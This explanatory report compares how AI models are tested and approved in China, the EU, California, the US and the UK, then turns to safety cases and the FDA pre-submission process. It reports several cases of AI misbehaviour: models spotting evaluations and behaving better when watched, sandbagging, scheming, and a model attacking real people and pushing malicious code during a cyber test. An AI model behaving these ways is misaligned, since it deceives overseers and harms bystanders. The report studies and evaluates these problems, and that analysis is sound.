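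A model that refuses every question passes the first refusal test but fails the second, which checks whether it answers the questions it should. These include questions about China's political system, ethnic groups, history and national heroes, so a provider cannot pass by making the model change the subject whenever China comes up. But the second test counts only whether the model answers, so a model that recited the official position would pass.

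For training data, the provider samples each source before and after collecting from it, and may not use a source in which more than 5% of the content is illegal or "unhealthy". It then filters all the data and checks what remains against the 96% and 98% marks. The mark for software checks is 98%, presumably because software misses some problems.

Some of the rules on personal data look much harder to meet. The 2025 standard tells assessors to sample at least 4,000 items and check that everyone whose personal information appears in them has consented, unless the law provides another basis. A company that trains on text from the open web probably could not have asked everyone mentioned there. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which published the English translation, doubts in its introductory note that the stricter measures are enforceable, because Chinese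 developers compete fiercely and release new models quickly.

### Who does the testing, and what follows a failure

A provider may carry out the safety assessment itself or hire an outside agency. If it does the work itself, SAC/TC260 requires signatures from the company's legal representative, the person responsible for the assessment and the person responsible for its legal part, though one person may sign in two of these capacities. Having to sign gives executives a reason to ask how staff got the numbers.

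For each requirement in the 2024 document, the report states that the service conforms, that it does not, or that the requirement does not apply. A provider that falls short must explain why. It can either argue, with proof, that it achieved the same effect another way, or describe what it has tried and how it plans to comply. A single shortfall changes the overall conclusion from "fully met" to "partially met". Neither the 2024 document nor the main text of its successor specifies when officials should refuse a filing, so a missed threshold does not by itself determine whether a filing is refused.

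The numbers also differ in weight. In 2024 the sizes of the question banks were recommendations, which could not affect the overall conclusion. In 2025 the 90% mark is a main requirement, while the refusal rates and bank sizes are in an appendix of reference methods. An applicant would still be unwise to treat the appendix as optional, because the standard is also meant as a reference for the officials who receive the filing.

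The rules do little to prevent coaching. The 2024 document does not require an outside agency to be independent of whoever prepared the model for the test, so one firm could advise the provider, write the questions and score the answers. Developers including Baidu, Alibaba, Huawei and DeepSeek also helped draft the 2025 version of the standard. They know better than most officials which tests are practical, but they also have an interest in thresholds that their own models can meet.

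### What a score of 90% proves

A random sample of 1,000 questions from a bank of 2,000 measures a model's performance on that bank quite precisely. A model that answers 92% of the bank acceptably is almost certain to pass, and one at 88% has less than a 1% chance. Luck matters more near the pass mark, where a model at 89% passes about 9% of the time on a single draw. The standard does not limit the number of draws, and a provider that drew five samples and reported the best one would pass about 37% of the time, assuming the model's answers stay the same.

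The pass mark also applies to an average over very different risks, so an answer with an ageist remark counts the same as one that helps a terrorist. If 50 of the 2,000 questions concern terrorism, a model that gets all 50 wrong loses only 2.5 percentage points. It could fail every question in three categories of that size and still score 92.5%. Separate pass marks for the gravest risks would fix this, although 50 questions are too few for a strict one because, by the rule of three, 50 clean answers are compatible with a failure rate as high as about 6%.

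A model that answers 90% of probing questions safely offers little protection against someone who keeps trying. At that rate, a person who asks ten independent questions of the same difficulty has about a 65% chance of getting at least one risky answer. Ordinary users will see far fewer risky answers, because most of them do not ask such questions.

The question bank raises a more serious doubt. The standard sets no minimum difficulty for the questions, and the provider has no reason to write hard ones. Under the 2025 standard, one suitable way to make a model safer is to build a bank of risk questions, use it to improve the model and then test again. The standard does not specify that this is the bank used for scoring, but it does not require the provider to keep the two separate. The FDA, by contrast, asks how a company kept its test data from the developers. If a provider has trained its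 model on the test questions, a high score may show only that the model has learned the answers.

Training to the test can still do some good, because a model that learns to handle 2,000 awkward questions may get better at similar ones it has never seen. Testing the finished model on new questions from someone other than the provider would show whether it has. If the model scores 95% on the provider's questions and 93% on the new ones, the training has carried over. If it scores 75% on the new ones, most of the apparent safety was memorisation. The number of services that complete the filing doesn't show which has happened, because better models and better coaching would both increase it.

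The pass mark probably does keep out services whose makers have done no safety work, and it requires every provider to maintain an up-to-date set of tests. Those are real gains from a rule that takes little effort to apply. Officials learn much less from it about which of two passing models is safer, or how either will behave when users try something that isn't in the test bank.

It also leaves out much of what worries researchers about the most capable models. In 2024, SAC/TC260 told providers to watch for AI that can deceive people, copy or modify itself, or help with malware or with biological and chemical weapons. It set no tests for these abilities, and the requirements of the 2025 standard no longer mention them.

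### Reports that developers write themselves

The EU's AI Act puts separate duties on the providers of general-purpose models. Most of the detail is in a code of practice, which providers may sign to show that they comply. Under the code's chapter on safety and security, providers of the most capable models give the EU's AI Office a model report. Each report describes the model, the serious risks the provider considered, the tests and safeguards, and why the provider judges the remaining risk acceptable. The report resembles a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Providers submit it without waiting for approval.

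Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties through the AI Office. According to *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (Martino Lena, 2026), the Office can demand documentation under Article 91 of the Act, run its own evaluations under Article 92, and request corrective measures under Article 93. Hungary has proposed also placing EU safety teams inside the companies.

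These powers let officials check whether a report is true, but they set no standard for how good the evidence must be. Martino Lena complains that the code names the stages at which a provider must disclose information and then lets the provider decide what is relevant and how to describe it. The code requires providers to justify some things, including their criteria for accepting a given level of risk, but largely leaves them to decide how much justification is enough.

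Her best example comes from the system card for GPT-6 Astra, the testing report OpenAI published with the model. OpenAI trained Astra to refuse dangerous requests, so it sometimes refused when testers tried to measure its dangerous abilities. A refusal does not show whether the model could have done the task. OpenAI assumed that it could have, and counted refusals as successes.

That choice can greatly change a result. Suppose testers set a model 100 dangerous tasks, and it completes 40, refuses 30 and fails at 30. Its score is 70% if refusals count as successes, 57% if they are left out and 40% if they count as failures. OpenAI took the cautious option of counting refusals as successes, which makes sense because users may find a way around the refusals. But a reader who compares one company's 70% with another's 40% might conclude that the second model is much less dangerous, even if the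 two behaved identically.

The same system card reports that Astra's reasoning had become harder to monitor. OpenAI released the model anyway, relying mainly on the model's underlying alignment (its tendency to act as its developers intend), and said it would not accept a further loss of monitorability. More testing could give a better estimate of how much monitorability had been lost, but someone would still have to judge how much loss is acceptable, and at present OpenAI makes that judgment itself.

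Martino Lena wants the AI Office to maintain a public list of the points in a model's life at which such judgments arise. Every provider would then have to state what it decided at each point and why. The Office could see which companies made unusual choices and question them. Reports would be easier to compare, and providers would find it harder to leave out an awkward decision. The list would not specify which choices are acceptable, and she does not want regulators to do so, because the technology moves too fast. A company could therefore explain every decision fully and still release a model that most outside experts would have held back.

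California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), passed in 2025, relies more on public disclosure. Large developers must publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risks. When they release a new frontier model, one of the most capable of its time, they must also publish a report that summarises their risk assessments and describes how much outside evaluators were involved. They must report serious safety incidents to the state, but they do not need its permission to release a model.

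California's SB 53 lets companies design their own safety practices, requires them to disclose the evidence, and makes public bodies responsible for checking it. In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on the law's first year, Ziosi (2026) defends this approach as an answer to a dilemma. Legislators who act before they understand the risks may entrench bad rules, but waiting leaves society exposed. New York and Illinois have adopted similar approaches. Checking is still the weaker part of the system. Ziosi says that California needs to strengthen its capacity for evaluation and make sure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. Those carrying out the law also still face the question of how much detail a company's safety framework must contain.

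Unlike a fixed test, a developer's own report can cover a danger that nobody had thought of when officials wrote the rules. But the developer also decides which dangers to look for. Publishing the report at least commits the developer to specific claims. If the developer claims that outsiders tested a safeguard for two weeks and found no way to bypass it, an official with the power to demand documents can ask for the test records.

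### The American framework

In the United States, government testing of new models grew out of agreements with individual companies. In May 2026 the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation announced that it would evaluate models from Google, Microsoft and xAI before deployment. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports that the center had also renegotiated its 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic.

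President Trump then considered a broader order with a 90-day review period. He rejected that draft on May 21 because he worried that it would weaken America's lead in AI. The Next Web describes the 90-day review as mandatory, while IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, describes it as voluntary. Executive Order 14409, which he signed on June 2, provides for a voluntary 30-day review.

The order gave officials 60 days to produce a classified set of benchmarks for advanced cyber capabilities and a framework for government access to models before release. The benchmarks include a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, after consulting other officials, according to Cooley's *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models* (2026). Under the framework, developers can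 ask whether a model qualifies and give the government access to it for up to 30 days. Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* explains that this period comes before the developer releases the model to "trusted partners", a small group that gets it early. The public may therefore wait considerably longer than 30 days.

An official says in Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) that the White House's AI framework was complete by its deadline, the start of August. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. On August 4 the White House reviewed the framework with a larger group that included Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. The White House had still not published it by October 13, when Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) listed what remained unclear, including which models the framework covers and who may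 read it.

What outsiders know of its terms comes mostly from people briefed at the August meetings, who spoke to the reporters behind Axios' *Scoop* (2026):

- *Coverage.* A covered model is closed (its developer does not publish the model itself), has state-of-the-art capabilities and poses a national security risk. The framework does not clearly define the last two conditions. It excludes open models, which anyone can download and run.
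- *Security.* During the review, the model stays in a high-security environment, with limits on employees' access and detailed logs of who uses it.
- *Reviewers.* Officials from several parts of the administration take part, with no single office in charge.
- *Version.* Officials encouraged companies to submit models as close to release as possible.

Results for an early version of a model may not hold for the finished one, which is why the FDA asks device makers exactly which version they tested. But if officials find a serious flaw in a nearly finished model, the developer has little time to fix it and a strong commercial reason to release it anyway.

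The order's benchmarks measure how capable a model is at cyber operations, and officials use them to decide whether the framework covers it. Neither the order nor the leaked terms specify what result a developer must then show to satisfy the reviewers, so an applicant in Washington may not know whether there is a target like China's 90%.

Keeping the test questions secret is sensible, because developers could train on published questions, and a published set of difficult cyber tasks might help attackers. Officials could still publish the subjects, the scoring rules and the threshold. This would avoid the main faults of two current approaches: China has published the pass marks but lets each provider write its own questions, and the White House has kept even the rules secret.

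Secrecy also favours the companies that saw the preview. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that a coalition from the left and the right wants the White House to publish the framework, and that officials largely left open-source developers out of the preview. A small company that expects to cross the threshold next year cannot design its tests around rules it has never seen, while its larger competitors have already commented on a draft. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the decision not to publish the framework "baffling" (Forlini, 2026, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*).

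The Federal Register text of the order does not authorise mandatory licensing, so the government cannot refuse a release under it. Forlini reports, however, that in June, the same month as the order, the government put Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 under export controls, which effectively withdrew both from sale. It then worked with the company to strengthen the models' security before they became available again. In July the government worked closely with OpenAI before the launch of GPT-5.6, and Google gave it early access to a cybersecurity model.

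Conner calls the result a "de facto" licensing system. The description seems accurate for the largest American developers. A company may decline to take part, but it has seen what officials can do to a model that worries them.

### British testers without a veto

The UK's AI Security Institute has tested models before release since 2023, when it was called the AI Safety Institute, but from the start it has avoided approving them. According to the Australian law firm Gilbert + Tobin, the institute's early position was that it would not designate any system as "safe" or take responsibility for release decisions. This protects the institute from blame for a judgment that its tests cannot support. But a developer can still truthfully say that the institute tested its model, and the public does not learn whether the model did well.

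The institute's reliance on companies' cooperation has long drawn complaints. In 2024 a committee of MPs asked the government to say which models the institute had been unable to obtain, and to name any developer that had refused, according to Computer Weekly. The institute still depended on that cooperation in 2026, when Anthropic chose not to give it access to Mythos 5.1 before release, as Martino Lena notes. A few days later Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to having outside evaluators embedded in it.

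The UK government says the law already regulates AI where people use it. In a parliamentary exchange that Westminster Brief records, a minister cited those existing rules, new powers over illegal content from chatbots, and additional voluntary requirements. Anneliese Dodds, a Labour MP, replied that testing before release had not stopped Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, from producing more than three million sexualised images, and she raised the idea of mandatory vetting.

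Her example does not clearly support mandatory vetting, because a power to refuse release would have helped only if the testers had looked for that particular harm and had a standard for how much of it was too much. A review of cyber capabilities alone, with or without a veto, would probably have let the same product through. The example does suggest that giving government testers access is not enough protection.

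### Should governments be able to refuse?

Bhutia's *Why the Hands-Off Approach to AI Regulation Is Ending* quotes an essay in which Amodei compares frontier models with aircraft and argues that the authorities should block or reverse a release if the model does not meet high safety standards. Sam Altman of OpenAI once favoured strict government oversight but now opposes approval before launch, because he says it would stifle innovation and make companies less competitive. Both men run companies that such a rule would affect, and a large developer can afford an expensive review more easily than a new competitor can, so the arguments on each side need support that does not depend on either man's endorsement.

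The main argument for a veto is that a tester without one depends on the developer for both access and a response to the findings. A developer under commercial pressure may fail to provide either when it matters most. A veto would also give developers the same incentive drug companies have to test more before they apply.

The comparison with drugs and aircraft is imperfect, though. Aviation authorities can refuse a certificate because engineers broadly agree on what a wing must withstand, but nobody has an equivalent figure for a general-purpose model. Without one, officials who had to approve or reject a model would probably rely on whatever they could count, as in the Chinese filing, or on private judgment, as the American framework seems to allow. In both cases, a company might spend months improving its score or its relations with officials without making the model much safer.

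Delay also has drawbacks that depend on the model. If a system can find software flaws, a 30-day delay keeps defenders from using it to find and repair them. Attackers may soon have something comparable anyway if rival developers are close behind or outside the government's reach. Early access for trusted partners partly addresses this by letting some defenders start work during the wait.

A company that runs a closed model on its own servers can withdraw it, as the case of Mythos 5 and Fable 5 showed, so a power to act quickly after release can partly replace a veto. But no one can control the copies of an open model once its developer has published it. The argument for checking before release is therefore strongest for open models with dangerous capabilities, which the American framework leaves out. Supporters of open models can object that a licensing rule would fall hardest on universities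 and small companies, which release most of their work openly and pose little danger. A high capability threshold would meet much of that objection, provided that officials published it.

In June, officials used export controls, under a law written for another purpose, to keep two models off the market. This also weakens the claim that the United States can choose to have no veto. A dedicated statute could at least require a published standard, a deadline, written reasons and a right of appeal. Without written reasons, a developer whose model officials have blocked cannot tell whether it needs stronger safeguards, better tests of its existing safeguards, or only a clearer account of tests it has already run.

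## Writing a safety case and having it reviewed

Where officials have set no pass mark, a developer has to argue that its test results show the model is safe enough. A safety case lays out that argument in steps, so a reviewer who disagrees can point to the step that fails.

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual parts of a safety case. A *claim* is a statement that is either true or false, such as "this model cannot find new flaws in a web browser". *Evidence* is a test result, an operating record or some other fact that the reviewer can trust. An *argument* explains why the evidence supports the claim.

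The author starts with the top claim, the sentence that the whole case has to establish. Its context must specify which version of the model it covers, with which tools, for which users, under what supervision and until when. The author then divides the top claim into sub-claims that together would make it true, and keeps dividing until evidence can settle each one. At every step, the author lists the *defeaters*, doubts that would invalidate the step if true, and must either answer each one or explain why the remaining risk is acceptable.

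Writers of safety cases can easily leave out the argument and attach a test result directly to a claim. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) finds this gap in a published framework for cyber abilities, where evidence alone supports the claim that a system poses no risk of a novel cyberattack. Without an argument, the reader does not learn why the tests should cover that risk.

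Dividing a claim also shows how quickly doubt builds up. A reviewer who is 95% sure of each of four independent sub-claims should be only 81% sure that all four are true. If one of them is false, the top claim may still be true, but the case no longer supports it.

### A small example

A company wants to claim that its new model cannot give an untrained person substantial help with a serious cyberattack on a water supplier. The context is the finished model in the company's chat service, with web search and a tool for running code, over the next six months. "Substantial help" means getting the person through a step at which they would otherwise fail. The case rests on four sub-claims:

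1. *Certain difficult steps stop untrained people.* The evidence is the judgment of security specialists, and an easier route that they overlooked would defeat it.
2. *The company's 40 test tasks fairly represent those steps.* Specialists wrote and checked the tasks. If the tasks are much harder than the real steps, a model could fail them and still be useful to an attacker.
3. *The model can do very few of the tasks.* It completed 2 of 40, or 5%. With so few tasks, the 95% confidence interval runs from under 1% to about 17%.
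4. *The tests brought out the model's full ability.* The evidence is a description of how the testers worked.

The description shows that the testers gave the model one attempt at each task, with the search and code tools switched off. Researchers call this under-elicitation, meaning that the model could do more than the test showed. The company tested a weaker system than the one it will sell, and users can also retry a task. If the 5% success rate is the model's chance of completing any task on each attempt, a user who makes 20 independent attempts at a task has a 64% chance of succeeding at least once. If the model always completes the same two tasks and never the others, retrying doesn't help. The testers could have distinguished these cases by running each task several times.

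Under-elicitation also limits what further testing can prove. Suppose a model without the dangerous ability would get a reassuring result 95% of the time, and a model with the ability would get one only 5% of the time if the testers did their job well. A reassuring result is then 19 times as likely from the harmless model, so a reviewer who began at even odds should be 95% confident that the model is harmless. But suppose there is also an even chance that the testers failed to bring out the ability, in which case the dangerous model looks just like the harmless one. The dangerous model then gets a reassuring result half the time (0.5 × 5% + 0.5 × 95%), and the reviewer's confidence falls to 66%. Repeating the tests in the same way can never raise it above 67%, because every repetition shares the same possible flaw.

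The company can repair the case by testing with the tools on, allowing many attempts, and asking outside specialists to get the best performance they can from the model. It could also remove the tools from the product and narrow the claim to match, although the doubt about repeated attempts would remain.

### The review of DeepMind's case

In May 2025 Google DeepMind published a safety case for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro. It concerned *scheming*, in which an AI system covertly pursues aims that its developers did not intend. DeepMind argued that the model could not do severe harm even if its aims were bad, which avoided the hard problem of proving that they were good. It reasoned that a model would need two abilities to do such harm: stealth at the level of the most skilled humans, and basic *situational awareness*, which is knowledge of what it is and where it is running. Gemini 2.5 Pro had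 done poorly on five tests of stealth and eleven of situational awareness.

An outside team then reviewed the published case. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind’s Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues, 2026) reports that six people each spent about a day a week on the review for three months. Their experience covered system safety, AI governance, machine learning and AI testing, though some had never worked on a safety case. Most of the authors belong to Arcadia Impact's AI Governance Taskforce. DeepMind clarified the top claim at the start and had a chance to comment on a draft, but otherwise took little part.

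The team used Assurance 2.0, a method that one of the authors, Robin Bloomfield, had developed with John Rushby. Its goal is "indefeasible confidence", meaning that no credible doubt remains that could change the conclusion. Reaching that goal requires someone to look for possible doubts, called defeaters, and deal with each one, rather than just collect more favourable results.

Each reviewer first read the safety case alone and wrote down doubts, so that the group would not settle too early on one person's view. The team then checked the scope and the logic, built its own description of the system, traced how harm could arise, and weighed the evidence. Finally, it wrote three *counter-cases*, structured arguments that the safety case had not established its conclusion.

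The first problem was the top claim, that the model "could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned". The supporting argument covered only harm through scheming, and the paper's abstract used the weaker phrase "almost certainly incapable". DeepMind had not defined severe harm, so the reviewers had to choose their own threshold of losses above $1 billion, at least 100 deaths, or thousands of casualties. They also could not tell whether "internal deployment" meant use within DeepMind or across Google, with its roughly 185,000 employees, or whether DeepMind had used the case to decide on deployment or had published it only as research.

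The reviewers also rejected a central premise, that people under ordinary workplace oversight cannot cause severe harm. DeepMind had inferred from it that an AI system under similar oversight would need exceptional stealth to cause such harm. The reviewers' stronger counterexample is a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike, which crashed 8.5 million Windows computers in July 2024, although nobody involved had hidden anything. Their other main example, a 2012 software error that cost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $460 million, is weaker because the loss was less than half of their own financial threshold for severe harm. The CrowdStrike case is still enough to refute the premise, which allows no exceptions.

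The reviewers counted about three distinct tests among the eleven for situational awareness, because nine of them checked much the same thing, whether the model noticed that it had to change a configuration file to finish its task. A model that understands its situation well might also fail these tests because it is bad at using tools. Only two of the five stealth tests gave meaningful support to DeepMind's claim. Most of the testing covered the model by itself, while a deployed system may have memory, tools and information that the model lacked in the tests.

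The reviewers graded the evidence by asking, as in the cyberattack example above, whether the results were more likely if a claim was true than if it was false. They gave the grades in words because they thought any numbers would be too subjective.

| Claim about Gemini 2.5 Pro | Support from the tests |
|---|---|
| It does not reliably show top human-level stealth on DeepMind's tasks | Moderate |
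| It lacks the stealth that would matter in real use | Weak |
| It does not reliably show the aware behaviour that these tests measure | Moderate |
| It lacks the basic situational awareness that would matter in real use | Weak |

The review narrowed the claim from what the model could do anywhere in a loosely defined deployment to how it had performed on particular tests, without finding that the model was dangerous.

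Some of the criticism may be too harsh. The reviewers set out to show that the system was unsafe, to counter the authors' natural bias towards finding it safe, and they held what may have been a research exercise to the standard of a deployment decision. DeepMind had already named about half of the defeaters on the reviewers' list. But it then said that the case would hold for the near future without estimating the remaining risks or explaining why they were acceptable, so readers could not act on the doubts it had acknowledged.

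The reviewers noticed many of the main problems on first reading, and the more experienced members noticed more. Barrett and colleagues say that with closer contact they could have rejected the case early and asked for the missing material. A few days of expert reading might therefore be enough to send back a weak case, and the longer analysis is better reserved for cases that pass this first reading.

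### The dispute over high assurance

Supporters of safety cases point to their long record. According to Feakins and colleagues, Britain formally introduced them for nuclear power in 1965, and industries including aerospace, carmaking and healthcare have since adopted them. Two 2024 papers that shaped the work on safety cases for AI, by Clymer and colleagues and by Buhl and colleagues, cite this history. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have included safety cases in their safety frameworks.

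Feakins and colleagues, who work on safety assurance at the University of York, reply that the record supports using safety cases for AI only if developers adopt the methods behind it. Engineers in the older industries start a safety case at the beginning of development and maintain it until they retire the system. They list the hazards, decide how much risk is acceptable, and change the design to reduce it. An aircraft engine is safe mainly because of decisions that engineers made long before they tested it against bird strikes. In many AI safety cases, developers start after training and argue that they have found nothing wrong.

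A safety case can easily become what safety engineers call "paper safety", a document that exists to justify a decision already made. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, has argued that writing safety cases is bad for developers' thinking and that they should concentrate on gathering evidence. A developer who has to defend the claim that a model is safe will tend to look for supporting evidence and explain away the rest. Bowen and colleagues similarly complain that developers could stop testing once they had a single convincing case. Feakins and colleagues answer that this misreads British military practice, where safety evaluation continues after release, but they accept that the criticism identifies a weakness in how AI developers have used safety cases so far.

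Outside review is one remedy for confirmation bias. As another, Clymer and colleagues suggested that the decision-maker also read a *risk case*, an argument that the system is dangerous. Feakins and colleagues object that industry authorities, including the UK Ministry of Defence, considered and rejected risk cases, and that the inventors of risk cases meant them to replace safety cases. The counter-cases in the DeepMind review try to show only that the developer has not proved its point, which is all a reviewer needs to show when the burden of proof is on the applicant.

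Greenblatt also doubts that companies will produce high-assurance cases, ones that show a very low risk of catastrophe, if extremely capable AI arrives within a few years. The DeepMind review partly supports this doubt. According to Barrett and colleagues, engineers who build systems that can cause severe harm typically have to show failure probabilities of around one in a billion. By the rule of three, a developer would need about three billion independent, realistic test cases with no failures to show that through testing alone. The reviewers conclude that behavioural tests alone cannot justify a high-stakes deployment. They want evidence about how the company controls changes, protects its testing equipment and governs itself, though that evidence would not produce a one-in-a-billion figure either.

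Review time is a smaller obstacle than it looks, because reviewers could work full-time. DeepMind expected its case to cover immediate successors within four months, and the review took three, so on that schedule the case would nearly have expired before anyone outside had checked it. But the reviewers worked one day a week, and six people working full-time could do the same work in under three weeks, plus the time the developer needs to reply.

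Lee and colleagues, most of them at Australia's national science agency, CSIRO, try to save time by making parts of a safety case reusable. They classify the claims, arguments and evidence that AI safety cases use, then combine them into templates and into patterns for recurring problems. One pattern is for systems that have no correct answers to test against. The writer of the safety case instead argues that the new system is no riskier than the current way of doing the job. They illustrate the approach with an AI system that evaluates government tenders. Much depends on the choice of baseline, as it does with substantial equivalence in medical devices.

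The two 2026 papers disagree about how much of the older practice applies to AI. Lee and colleagues stress that developers discover what a model can do after training it, and that a supplier may update the model inside someone else's product without notice. Feakins and colleagues think that the traditional methods still apply and that AI researchers have not used them enough. Which view is right depends on whether a developer can identify training decisions that made the model safer and show that they worked. Developers can sometimes identify one, such as changing the training to limit the model's knowledge of biological weapons. Even then, the safety case depends on tests of whether the model still has that knowledge.

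### When the model suspects a test

Tests of behaviour support a safety case only if the model behaves in the test as it would in use. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), written for the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that many of the properties that make it possible to oversee AI agents are weakening. In 96% of runs of one pre-release test, Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to a Chinese news report on AISI's findings, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026).

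By the rule of three, 300 clean runs put the failure rate below about 1%. But if the model's reasoning raised the possibility of a test in 96% of those runs, only 12 remain, and 12 clean runs are compatible with a failure rate as high as 22%. This reading is pessimistic, because a model can consider that possibility and still behave normally. A developer who wants credit for all 300 runs has to show that the model behaved normally even when its reasoning raised the possibility of a test.

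Evidence on that point is thin. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) cites Anthropic's audit of Mythos 5.2. Investigators looked at the model's internal activity, and in 43% of transcripts a judge connected awareness of a test to a concrete choice the model made. The share for Opus 5.5, another Anthropic model, was 36%. cheema criticizes Anthropic for barely estimating whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

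*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a quick experiment on a related model, Fable 5.2. The model was given a task that tempted it to cheat, with or without a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Fable 5.2 took the forbidden shortcut in 34% of runs without the line and 7% with it, while the rate for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%. This is one artificial task, and peralice calls the work very tentative. If the effect is general, though, a test that the newer model can recognise as a test could make it appear to cheat only about a fifth as often as it otherwise does.

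Safety tests can also make a model look less safe than it is in real work. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how AI agents handled warnings and restrictions in OpenAI's safety tests and in similar real work. All six models they studied did worse in the tests. Telling an agent that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for shifted the results substantially, and a false description shifted them in the opposite direction from a true one. A model that has guessed the wrong purpose may be trying to meet criteria that the test doesn't use. Reviewers therefore cannot correct for test awareness by marking down every good score.

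Bad behaviour in a test is easier to interpret. During an AISI cyber evaluation in July 2026, Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, reran the situation in simulation and found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. They recommend that testers treat such behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning describes the scene as a simulation. A developer should not be able to dismiss a failure because the model thought it was in a test.

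Good behaviour in a test is ambiguous evidence of safety. Newer models did better than Mythos 5, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether this is due to improved training or awareness of the test. The disagreement matters for a safety case because only better training would carry over to real use.

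Test awareness undermines claims about ability somewhat less than claims about conduct, because a model that knows it is being tested may still try its best. The danger is that it will deliberately underperform, which is known as *sandbagging*. CMS's *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026) summarises an earlier AISI report, which found that models could sometimes sandbag when told to but gave no evidence that they did so spontaneously. The models in that report are now about a year old or more. Checking a model's written reasoning for signs of sandbagging is also becoming less reliable. According to 凤凰网科技, GPT-6 Astra can solve mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes without writing out any working, while earlier models could only do this for problems that would take about six minutes. A model that can do that much unwritten reasoning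 could suspect it was being tested without showing this in its text.

Developers can still strengthen this part of a safety case by running matched tests with and without cues that reveal the tests' purpose, reporting both results, and comparing them with records of real use, as OpenAI has begun to do. Chow (2026) reports in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* that Chinese models also developed test awareness, going from almost none to near the American level within months.

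DeepMind's 2025 argument has weakened quickly for the same reason. It relied partly on Gemini 2.5 Pro's lack of basic situational awareness. In 2026 a later Google model, Gemini 4 Argon, wrote in its reasoning that an evaluator was reading its chain of thought. This doesn't show that the model would pass DeepMind's eleven tests, but Google would now find it hard to base a safety case for its newest models on the claim that they lack situational awareness.

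## Asking the reviewer before submitting

The team that reviewed DeepMind's safety case thought that closer contact with the company would have let them send the case back early. The FDA offers device makers that kind of contact before they run their main study. In a Pre-Submission, the formal and currently free route, a company describes its plans, asks questions and gets a written answer, followed by a meeting if it wants one.

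Much of the benefit depends on timing. If the stroke company learns before its study that the FDA would prefer MRI results and more than two hospitals, it can rewrite the plan in a few weeks. If it learns this from a deficiency letter, it has to find new patients while its application is on hold. *510(k) Pre-Submission Meetings*, which the National Institutes of Health wrote for small companies, recommends asking when the device is near its final design and the study plan is detailed. A company that asks much sooner will have too many open questions for the FDA to give useful advice, and one that waits may already have paid for data that the agency considers insufficient.

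### What to send

FDA's *Requests for Feedback and Meetings for Medical Device Submissions* (2025) explains what belongs in the package. The company describes the device, its proposed intended use and any earlier dealings with the agency about it. The company also names the kind of submission it plans to make, explains its proposal and the reasons for it, and asks its questions. If it wants a meeting, it suggests an agenda and at least three dates, and can ask for particular experts, such as a statistician.

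The FDA finds it hard to deal with more than three or four substantial topics at once. The most effective requests typically have no more than seven to ten questions, including sub-questions. The stroke company might ask about its reference standard, its statistical plan and its predetermined change control plan. The agency highly recommends asking about change control plans, which few AI device makers have used so far.

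FDA staff can't judge a test plan properly until the company has settled the intended use and the route to market. If the stroke company is still deciding whether to claim that its software can rule out a stroke, it should decide that before asking about its test plan. The FDA also recommends having only one request open at a time for each device, because its answer to one might change its answer to another.

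### A bad question and a good one

FDA staff will not predict the outcome of a review, design a study or assess the results in advance, so they won't answer many of the questions a company would most like answered. They won't say whether 300 scans will be enough for clearance, because that would mean making a decision on evidence that doesn't exist yet. They also won't tell a company how to establish which patients had a stroke, because designing the study is the company's job.

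A better question puts forward a specific plan:

> We will count a patient as having had a stroke if an MRI within three days shows one. For patients without an MRI, three neuroradiologists who have not seen the software's output will decide by majority, using the CT scan and hospital records. Is this reference standard acceptable for software that prioritises scans but does not diagnose?

A reviewer can accept this or object to part of it. For instance, the reviewer might object that doctors may order an MRI mainly for patients whose CT scan was inconclusive, so the two groups could differ in ways that affect the results. The company could then propose giving every patient in the study an MRI, or reporting the two groups separately.

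The request can include preliminary data if they help explain the proposal. For example, a pilot sensitivity of 85% would show why the company plans to include 471 stroke patients instead of 108. The company may also ask how to interpret ambiguous early results, but it may not submit a finished study to find out whether it would pass.

Open-ended questions such as "Does the FDA have any other comments?" tend to produce little feedback. Reviewers concentrate on the material relevant to the questions, so a company that wants an opinion on its cybersecurity plan has to ask for one. If reviewers do not comment on a topic, that does not mean they agree with the company's approach. They may later demand more evidence on it, even if the company described it in the package.

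### The answer, the meeting and the minutes

| When | What happens |
|---|---|
| Within 15 days | FDA staff accept the request or put it on hold as incomplete |
| Within 30 days | The company and the FDA agree on a meeting date, if the company wants a meeting |
| By day 70, and at least 5 days before any meeting | The FDA sends its written feedback |
| Usually days 70 to 75 | They meet for an hour, normally by video or telephone |
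| Within 15 days of the meeting | The company sends draft minutes |
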